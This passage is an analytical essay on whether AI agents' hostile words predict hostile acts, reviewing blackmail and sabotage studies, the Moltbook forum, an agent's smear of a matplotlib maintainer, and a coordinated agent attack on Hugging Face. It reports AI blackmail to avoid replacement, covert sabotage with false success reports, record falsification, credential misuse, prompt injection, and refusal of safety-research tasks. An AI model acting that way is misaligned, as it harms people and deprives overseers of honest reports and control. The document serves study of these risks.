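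A probe that works in a laboratory may also fail elsewhere. Henry cites a 2021 study of a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to track one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset. He also cites Bailey and colleagues, who made a probe miss every case it was meant to catch, but they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Anthropic never used its feature readings as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, so training did not directly reward the model for escaping the monitor.

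People reading Moltbook could not make any of these measurements. Companies such as Anthropic run their models on their own servers and return only text, so even an operator whose agent used Claude could not see the model's internal activity. An operator using an open-weight model could record the activity, or recreate it later by running the same model on the same text. Recreating it would require the agent's full context, which the forum did not store. Running a different model on a posted manifesto would show how that model processes the text, but it would not explain why the original model wrote it.

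## Whether hostile words predict hostile acts

An assessor who can't measure a model's internal activity can still compare what its agents write with what they do. Both the words and the acts can be hostile or not, and researchers have recorded an example of each of the four combinations.

### Four combinations of words and acts

Some agents are hostile in both words and acts. Lynch and colleagues report that a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision.

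Other agents talk rebelliously but still do their work. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious. The model began to object to being shut down or monitored and to ask for more autonomy, but it stayed helpful, even on tasks it said conflicted with its preferences.

Lynch and colleagues' simulations also include a hostile act without hostile words. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to, then posted a routine report that the run had completed successfully.

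Most agents presumably produce neither hostile words nor hostile acts. In control runs for Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, 16 models could read an executive's secrets but had no motive to use them, and none attempted blackmail.

Assessors should worry most about harmful acts without hostile words, because nothing in the agent's text gives anyone a reason to investigate. Such acts could also make up most of the harm, even if hostile talk is a good warning sign. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 agents.

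| | Did something harmful | Did nothing harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote hostile posts | 2 | 8 |
| Wrote nothing hostile | 20 | 970 |

Here, 20% of the agents that wrote hostile posts did harm, compared with 2% of the others. But an assessor who investigated only the agents that wrote hostile posts would miss 20 of the 22 harmful agents.

### The blackmail study

Each model in Anthropic's study played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with a model that had the opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information, but the researchers closed off gentler options, for example by including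 emails that implied colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind.

The researchers ran this version 100 times per model. They also ran another version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, so that the only motive was to avoid being replaced.

| Model | Blackmail rate with goal conflict and replacement | With replacement only |
|---|---|---|
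| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's results suggest that it blackmailed Kyle to serve the goal in its instructions, since it stopped when that goal was removed. For Claude Opus 4, the threat of replacement alone was enough to lead to blackmail. Explicitly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate in the main version from 96% to 37%. Every model behaved well in the control runs, so good behaviour in ordinary work would not have revealed which ones would blackmail someone.

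Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and that it was a test in 64.8%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

This is some evidence that staged tests understate how badly a model would behave in a real situation. However, the model decided for itself in each run whether the scenario was real, so a more cautious line of reasoning could have produced both the suspicion and the restraint. The instruction to consider that question also lowered Claude's overall blackmail rate, from at least 86% without it to between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs where the model reached no verdict.

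### What later models did

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI almost never blackmail anyone in this test, and Leike's "essentially 0" is based on results like this. Kutasov and colleagues found that the choice of training examples affects how much misbehaviour falls. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something harmful in similar scenarios, which reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

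Lynch and colleagues ran the sabotage scenario 20 times with each of 12 recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did. But several models often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stopped or altered the experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

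An agent that overrides its operator and reports doing so has still acted without authorisation, but the operator can reverse the action. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they adjusted the scenario until a few of the models failed. Gemini committed covert sabotage about as often in runs where it mentioned a possible test (7 of 12) as in runs where it didn't (4 of 8), so Claude Opus 4's restraint in apparent tests may not be typical.

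In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether coding assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case of sabotage in four frontier models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. A refusal can look rebellious in a transcript, but it lets the operator know that the model won't do the task.

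### Stated values and actual choices

If words predicted acts well, developers could learn a lot just by asking a model how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests, including the blackmail study's scenarios. Each model predicted how often it would show a given behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, in various situations. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions tracked its behaviour perfectly across situations, and 0 that they did not track it at all.

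The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" produced a similar correlation of 0.28, and using other models' predictions about themselves produced a higher one of 0.35. The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general rather than themselves. Where a high rate meant harm, they also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

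For the blackmail study's scenarios, asking the models gave a correlation of 0.19, while watching them in new scenarios of the same kind gave 0.56. This favours testing over asking, although watching did much worse in most of the other tests and averaged only 0.14.

Models' statements do predict some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose between 72 donation recipients. When a simulated user later asked where to donate, the models' advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about less preferred recipients.

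The preferences had much less influence on the models' work. Two models answered reading questions slightly more accurately when correct answers would earn money for a recipient they preferred. One of them improved from 88.9% to 89.5%. Another model showed the opposite pattern. In longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, though they tested too few cases to rule out a small one.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found a similar gap between models' preferences and their effort. Seven models had consistent preferences about matters such as which nationalities' lives to save. The researchers told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a favoured cause 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.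 They preferred the work of models that were simply urged to do well 76.8% of the time, so they could detect extra effort.

Models can also act more selfishly than they talk. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their moves in three social dilemmas, games in which helping oneself can hurt the group. The models stated more concern for other people and the environment than their moves showed.

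These studies suggest that a model's words predict its other words better than they predict its work. An agent that writes contemptuous posts might therefore give people worse advice but still write sound code, so an assessor should check both. None of the studies measured what agents did after writing hostile posts to one another, which would be the most direct test.

### Polite agents that misbehave

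Reassuring words can be as uninformative as hostile ones. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents running on three models made a strong or absolute commitment to comply in every run. Under pressure, they broke it in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM. Because every agent made the commitment, it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not help predict which runs would end in a breach.

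An agent can object to a request while carrying it out. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models ordinary office tools and unethical workplace requests, such as leaking an employee's medical records. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it carried out the harmful request while refusing or objecting in words. That is about 0.7% of all trials, since the models usually made no tool call. Both figures may be too high, because an AI judge sorted the cases, and when one of the researchers checked a small sample, they confirmed only about two-thirds of those the judge had put in this category.

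Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same divergence in all six frontier models they tested. They compared each model's tool calls with its final message, so some models may have fetched forbidden records and then declined to pass them on. This is better than leaking the records, but a reader who saw only the refusal would not know that the agent had opened them.

Other hostile statements fail to predict acts because the agent cannot do what it describes. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they have no means of delivering. A threat can be empty in the same way. An agent may announce a secret network on a forum but have no tool to create one.

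An assessor who relies on words can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's risk. On present evidence, treating the GPT-4.1 that claimed to be conscious as a saboteur would exaggerate its risk, though *Consciousness Cluster* acknowledges that it did not test the model's actions extensively. When a user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring, but it did so openly. Trusting Gemini's routine report would have been more dangerous, because the team would have used a model that had never received the approved change.

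### Training on hostile or rebellious text

Hostile talk could also matter indirectly, if developers later train models on it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) fine-tuned models on posts from the forum and asked them the questions Betley and colleagues had used to detect emergent misalignment. Alignment scores fell to between 70% and 80%, but training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered them by a similar amount. The drop therefore seems to come from social media text in general. The test also measured only what the models said.

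In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch. When stories and articles about misbehaving AIs made up about 1% of the training text, the models chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions 51% of the time, up from 45%. The rate did not rise on questions that the added text did not cover, and the increase disappeared after ordinary assistant training. Adding text about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, lowering the rate from 45% to 9%.

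Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect on actions rather than chosen answers. Training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Text about how AIs behave can therefore change what an agent does, although in this experiment the change was for the better.

Training can also make a model's conduct worse without teaching it any hostile talk. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on invented records of agents using tools. In a version of Anthropic's tests, the model became more likely to leak confidential documents, a risk that searching the training data for manifestos would not have revealed. Even a model trained on harmless records leaked them 15.5% of the time, and filtering harmful actions out of the other records made little difference. Blackmail rates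 stayed below 3%.

Rebellious text seems to have its clearest effect on what models say. After training on 600 examples of claiming to be conscious, GPT-4.1 began asking for autonomy, which the examples never mentioned. Instructing it to act as if it were conscious, without any training, shifted its stated preferences even more. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) trained models on text about autonomy and self-preservation and found that the parts of cooperative behaviour it measured, such as accuracy under pressure from a user, did not change together. A model that has learned to talk about freedom may therefore become less reliable in one respect but not in another.

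### Whether a harmful model would announce it

If models that mean harm usually hide it from their operators, a hostile post could even be reassuring. Suppose that careless misaligned models would write one with probability 0.6, careful ones with probability 0.05 and well-behaved models with probability 0.2. If half of all misaligned models are careful, the likelihood ratio is

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 1.6,

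and the post raises the estimate. If nine in ten are careful, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and the same post lowers it. A silent forum would be no comfort in that case, because careful models would be the least likely to post.

The usual reply is that today's models often state bad intentions openly. The blackmail study supports this. Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair was "risky and unethical" and then recommended it, and GPT-4.5 wrote that the best strategic move was to exploit Kyle's "sensitive personal situation". Anthropic had asked the models to deliberate before acting, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as frank in the later sabotage scenario. It reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team and concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly."

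However, the models wrote these passages in their reasoning, and their messages to people were often much more guarded. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 sent Kyle an email that only hinted at the affair, and noted in its reasoning that this kept "plausible deniability". In another run, it told Kyle's wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated company alert. Gemini left the sabotage out of its status report. A Moltbook post is a message to an audience, so it is more like the email than the reasoning. The models' openness in their reasoning is therefore a good reason to read an agent's logs, but little reason to expect its posts to reveal its plans.

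Written reasoning is also an incomplete record, since a model can act on considerations it never writes down. Specific questions about finished work may help. Gemini admitted the change after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left anything out. It then wrote that the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission".

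## What hobbyist agents were able to do

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on software that hobbyists had installed to carry out tasks for them, whereas Sydney could do little more than threaten people. According to the newsletter Big Technology, this ability to act set the forum apart from "a bunch of crazed AIs shouting at one another online".

### What an OpenClaw agent could reach

According to OpenClaw's security documentation, an agent can run any command on the computer's command line, read and write files, use network services and, if its operator connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. Command-line access matters most because it lets the agent install programs, copy folders or delete backups. The agent can also control a browser, and if that browser is signed in to the owner's accounts, it can reach whatever they hold, which may include email and saved payment details. When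 a company's staff share an agent, the documentation advises against signing it in to personal Apple or Google accounts or password managers.

The operator grants this access, sometimes just by keeping the default settings. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval, which its documentation describes as an intentional choice for a personal assistant. It offers a sandbox that limits what commands can touch, but the operator has to turn it on. The documentation is undated, so some defaults may have been different when Moltbook opened. The documentation recommends starting with the least access that works, but an agent can't help with email without access to the mailbox.

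An agent with this much freedom can surprise its owner without being hostile. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore sites for agents. He later found that it had made him a profile on a dating platform and was screening possible matches.

### The case for watching access instead of words

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, at first called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" is the point at which AI begins to improve very rapidly. Platformer noted that the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake. Fortune reports that he later called the forum a "dumpster fire", and Futurism quotes his warning against running the software at home: "you are putting your computer and private data at a high risk". He had run his own agent in an isolated environment. But he still thought large networks of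 capable agents were new and hard to predict.

*Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) describes a more specific worry among security researchers about what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text, and can communicate with the outside world. Someone can then plant an instruction in a web page or post, and an agent that follows it may send its owner's data to a stranger. Removing any one of the three should prevent this kind of theft, but not every kind of damage. For example, an agent could follow a planted instruction to delete files without communicating with the outside world.

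George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that the agents' conversations were "mostly performative", but that the forum was a live demonstration of what security researchers had been warning about. Researchers had already found 14 fake add-ons for OpenClaw that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected users' computers. People had made these add-ons to steal, and they could work even if no agent resented humans.

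Moltbook exposed agents to untrusted text by design, since they regularly loaded posts by strangers. OpenClaw's documentation says that prompt injection is "not solved" and can happen even when only the owner can message the agent. It describes system prompt instructions as soft guidance and tool restrictions as the firm limits. For example, an agent without access to a command line can't run a stranger's command, even if it disregards a line in SOUL.md telling it to ignore strangers.

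The harm a post could do therefore depended on its readers as well as its author. An agent that took a joke about deleting owners' calendars literally could delete its owner's calendar, while a sincere call to revolt would do nothing if every agent that read it could only write replies.

### Dangerous instructions on the forum

The security firm 10a Labs tried to measure how much harmful material agents encountered (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). It collected 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts from the forum's first seventeen days, and a language model labelled 18.28% of the posts as harmful.

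| Label | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic: insults, harassment and hate speech | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative, including anti-human rhetoric | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious: scams, theft of passwords and harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but with no further label | 513 | 0.22% |

The smallest of the three named categories contains most of the direct danger to an owner's computer. It includes requests for agents to run commands, install untrusted add-ons, hand over their account credentials or send their traffic through a stranger's server. These requests often appeared in ordinary discussions about trading or agent software, so an agent that avoided the forum's angrier discussions would still have been exposed to them.

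The larger categories are less reliable. When experts at 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and the firm warns that this label may be applied too broadly. Even the malicious category includes posts that seem unlikely to compromise a computer. About 5% of it consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse, all from two accounts.

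Two spam campaigns on 31 January show that tone is a poor indicator of danger. One consisted of 5,295 posts, nearly 5,000 of which appeared within a single minute. Their slogan included "AI Agents United – No more humans", but the posts were offering to trade upvotes. The other campaign's 1,884 posts opened with "Hello all! happy to be here" and contained a prompt injection, hidden text posing as system instructions that tried to make agents upvote and follow the spammer. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. If the model flagged all these posts, that operator was behind about a sixth of the harmful total.

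Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for posts that might lead other agents to act. They searched 39,026 posts for words and phrases such as "run", "use", "must" and "how to", and classed a post as action-inducing if it contained at least one. They counted 7,173 such posts, or 18.4%. This method would count a post saying "I use a diary to remember my owner's birthday", though it doesn't ask anyone to do anything. The percentage is almost the same as 10a Labs' figure, but only by coincidence, because the two studies measured different things.

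The same study sorted 5,712 comments by keyword to see how other agents responded. Most were neutral. Posts with action-inducing language drew a larger share of warnings and a slightly smaller share of endorsements than other posts, and toxic replies were rare in both groups. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents enforcing norms without human supervision. They may be right, but posts about running commands naturally attract words like "unsafe", even in comments that only discuss security. There were also so few comments that at least 85% of the posts had no reply in the data, and a warning helps only if an agent reads it before acting.

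Neither study could determine whether any agent had carried out an instruction. The posts show that agents were exposed to dangerous text, which they could have acted on as far as their permissions allowed.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026, did turn hostility into action. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is the maintainer's detailed account of the case. Shambaugh is a volunteer, and people download matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, about 130 million times a month. He rejected the agent's change, which was meant to make the software faster, because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code. He had also written up the task to give new programmers practice, and the maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making anyway.

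The agent researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and claimed he had rejected the code out of insecurity: "He tried to protect his little fiefdom." It made up some of the details. The agent linked to the post from the matplotlib discussion, where other developers would see it. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later published an apology, but left the attack online.

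The agent did real but limited damage. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with it, usually from people who had read only its version of events. Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and the publication apologised. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, because he recognised his attacker as an agent and had time to publish a reply the next day.

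The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, to protect the operator's data. The operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog frequently, and supervised it with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for another six days.

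The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to support free speech, not to stand down, and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Other lines, about having strong opinions and swearing when it suits the moment, resemble the advice in OpenClaw's personality guide. The file doesn't mention retaliation, and the agent broke its "only real rule", which begins "Don't be an asshole".

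### Disposition or setup

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a person wrote it at 5%. Activity records support his low estimate for a human author. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that stretch. But the operator could have sent it a one-line order at any point during that time without leaving a public trace. The only evidence about whether this happened is the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has good reason to deny it.

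Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think whether a person ordered the attack or the agent chose it, because both possibilities are bad. Either anyone can now order a cheap, untraceable smear, or software will attack people who get in its way. He is right as far as potential victims are concerned, but the difference matters to anyone assessing misalignment, because an attack ordered by a person would be misuse, not misalignment.

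Even if nobody ordered it, the attack doesn't reveal much about any particular model. The operator switched between models from several companies, and Shambaugh's account doesn't identify the one that wrote the post. The SOUL.md file also made a combative reply more likely, which makes the attack weaker evidence of misalignment. The source of the file's most combative lines is unclear, because the agent could edit the file and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. The agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on, so the forum may have influenced it, though nobody has shown that it did.

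However, the instructions don't fully explain the attack. Many people would tell an employee to hold their ground and would be appalled if the employee then published a smear. If a model regularly responds to such mild encouragement by attacking a named person, that disposition is worrying even if the model wouldn't attack without the encouragement. One attack isn't enough to show how regularly this happens, and Shambaugh found no others by this agent.

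Researchers could separate the two causes by staging the same rejection many times, with a blog that nobody outside the test can read. They would give several models either the default SOUL.md or Rathbun's version, with and without a memory of Moltbook. Suppose one model attacked the maintainer in 15 of 100 runs with Rathbun's file but never with the default, and a second model never attacked with either file. That would mean Rathbun's file triggered the attacks, but only in a model already inclined to respond that way.

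Nobody seems to know how common such cases are outside the laboratory. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) cited Shambaugh's case and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

### How access changes the cost of ignoring a post

Giving an agent a password does not change why it wrote yesterday's manifesto. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the hostility is sincere, in the sense that the agent would act on it given the means, the estimate should stay at 1% after learning that the agent can read its owner's email. What changes is the expected loss from ignoring the post:

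expected loss = chance that the hostility is sincere × damage the agent could then do.

The figures below are invented.

| What the agent can do | Possible damage | Expected loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Write replies on one forum | $100 | $1 |
| Run commands in a sandbox, with its own accounts | $2,000 | $20 |
| Use its owner's files, email and payment details | $50,000 | $500 |

If checking the agent's logs costs $50, it is worthwhile only in the last case, although the post and the chance that it is sincere are the same in all three. The damage has to include harm to other people. Rathbun's sandbox protected the operator's data but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only public information and a blog to attack him.

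An operator can also reduce the expected loss by limiting the agent's access, without deciding whether the agent meant what it wrote. The usual objection is that this makes the agent less useful. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, wrote that removing OpenClaw's access leaves you with "ChatGPT with extra steps". But some limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness. Rathbun's operator could have let the agent keep fixing bugs and asked only to approve its blog posts before they went online.

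## The agents' messages in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Shambaugh could see only what his attacker published, but investigators of this attack could also see what the agents did and read the reasoning they wrote beforehand. People who studied this evidence still disagreed about what it meant.

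### What the investigators had

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

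The investigators at first had roughly 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI later supplied a nearly complete set. To check it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for their senders, and they found the likely sender of 99. They learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. An earlier search had missed this.

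### Why the agents joined

The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues about an automated grader. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the false belief spread across the board and helped cause the attack. Many people at first thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* admits to having made this mistake. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers before the attack.

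Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
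| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Cotra, writing separately, said that most of the attackers wanted information about the grader rather than answer keys. That contrast looks too sharp, since 89 of the 100 in the table also showed an interest in solutions or earlier attempts. The analyst judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly motivated by the grader and about 30% by solutions or earlier attempts. But the investigators thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the tags in detail.

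### Whether the agents knew it was wrong

The agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. This makes it unlikely that the agents, at least those in the sample, innocently misunderstood the test.

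A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent complied, writing "Clear VETO, do not email." The name it gave for the objector matches that of an agent behind two of the attack's key discoveries, so the agent that objected to the email had apparently helped break into Hugging Face's systems.

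Messages could also remove an agent's doubts. In an essay written with AI assistance, Venkatesh Rao describes a case from OpenAI's account in which an agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" with a deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. As in the experiments on group influence, agents could push one another towards caution or away from it.

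The same pressure may partly explain why agents joined so quickly. After one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation among those already on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. But these agents had also learned that the attack could work, so the rise can't be attributed to persuasion alone.

A search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human, though three to six briefly considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify. Some raised the alarm on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

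### Help and sacrifice

Agents on the board routinely shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. Some also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from them. They called this "sacrifice", and one coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Recruiters pressed reluctant agents. One agent tried to delay its experiment by two hours, was urged to honour its commitment, and apparently decided to go ahead.

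Some of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, so these exchanges may show less loyalty than they seem to. These volunteers had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the grader to fail them for it. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that had first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own shortly before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its result too great.

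Training may account for much of the cooperation. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also says it trained these agents while other agents were already using an unsanctioned board, so the training could have rewarded that behaviour directly. The agents' help for one another is therefore weak evidence that they had formed a loyalty of their own. Such cooperation is still dangerous, because agents trained to help one another evidently didn't stop when the shared project became an attack.

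### No manifesto

Wijk and colleagues report no hostility towards people and no demand for autonomy. The harshest feeling in their examples was between agents, when one suspected that somebody reckless or malicious had overwritten its work.

This absence is only moderately reassuring, because the investigators did not look for contempt or a wish for freedom in any of their twelve searches of the full transcript set. They searched for subjects such as helping peers, deceiving humans and tampering with records. They also asked an AI to look for anything interesting, and it found conflicts between agents, though many of its claims were wrong. If the board had been full of manifestos, the investigators would probably have found some that way or in the messages they read themselves, but they might have missed a handful among 70,000 messages.

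The search for deception found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and the examples were weak. When they planned to falsify their records, their stated purpose was always to fool the grader. But people rely on the same records, so an agent could have misled a human reviewer without thinking about humans.

Many agents also sought more access than their task allowed. PropensityLabs would have classed this as resource seeking, but these agents obtained real credentials and usually said they were trying to pass a test.

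### How far the findings can be trusted

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation. These left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Anyone trying to establish the agents' disposition would need answers to all three. The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July, although agents later compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

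OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Because it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, many of the published examples are paraphrases. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves, so they could not repeat a scene with one message changed.

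The three investigators could not read all the text in six days, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read it. Wijk and colleagues report that these analyst agents often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript they are reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators worry that such summaries made the agents seem more honest and more impressive than they were. They also could not rule out that the analysts had lied, though they noticed no instance of it.

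Because of this bias, people frightened by the agents' coordination might be relying on an exaggerated summary, while people reassured by the lack of deception might be relying on a charitable one.

### Civilisations, a warning shot, or bad engineering

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a viral essay about the findings, in which he described three successive AI "civilizations" at OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports that he named two of the leading agents Philip and Alexander, after the Macedonian kings. When critics objected, Patel replied that he would also call an alien species a civilization if it organised itself this way, and that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

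Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and, as quoted by Platformer, said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with cases from six months earlier, in which single agents cheated on tests. She argued that another increase of that size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. The comparison is useful, but the percentage is an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident is to takeover. The agents were concerned with a grader, so it is also unclear whether they would cooperate as readily on a project with no test to pass.

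Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who argues that AI will never be conscious, objected to Patel's language. He said it could distract readers from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, and might persuade some that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. This is a good objection to describing the agents as giddy or frustrated, but it has less force against Cotra, because an agent can be misaligned without feeling anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the attackers to a chess program, "just a program pursuing its objectives" (quoted in Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

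In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the institute, calls talk of autonomy or intent a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. OpenAI's own chronology gives her a good deal of support. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using such a board during a test, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop.

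Khlaaf's argument does more to explain how the agents could carry out the attack than why they did. Better engineering might have prevented it, but a different model in the same badly secured environment might have reported that its task was impossible, so the company's carelessness and the model's behaviour can both be at fault.

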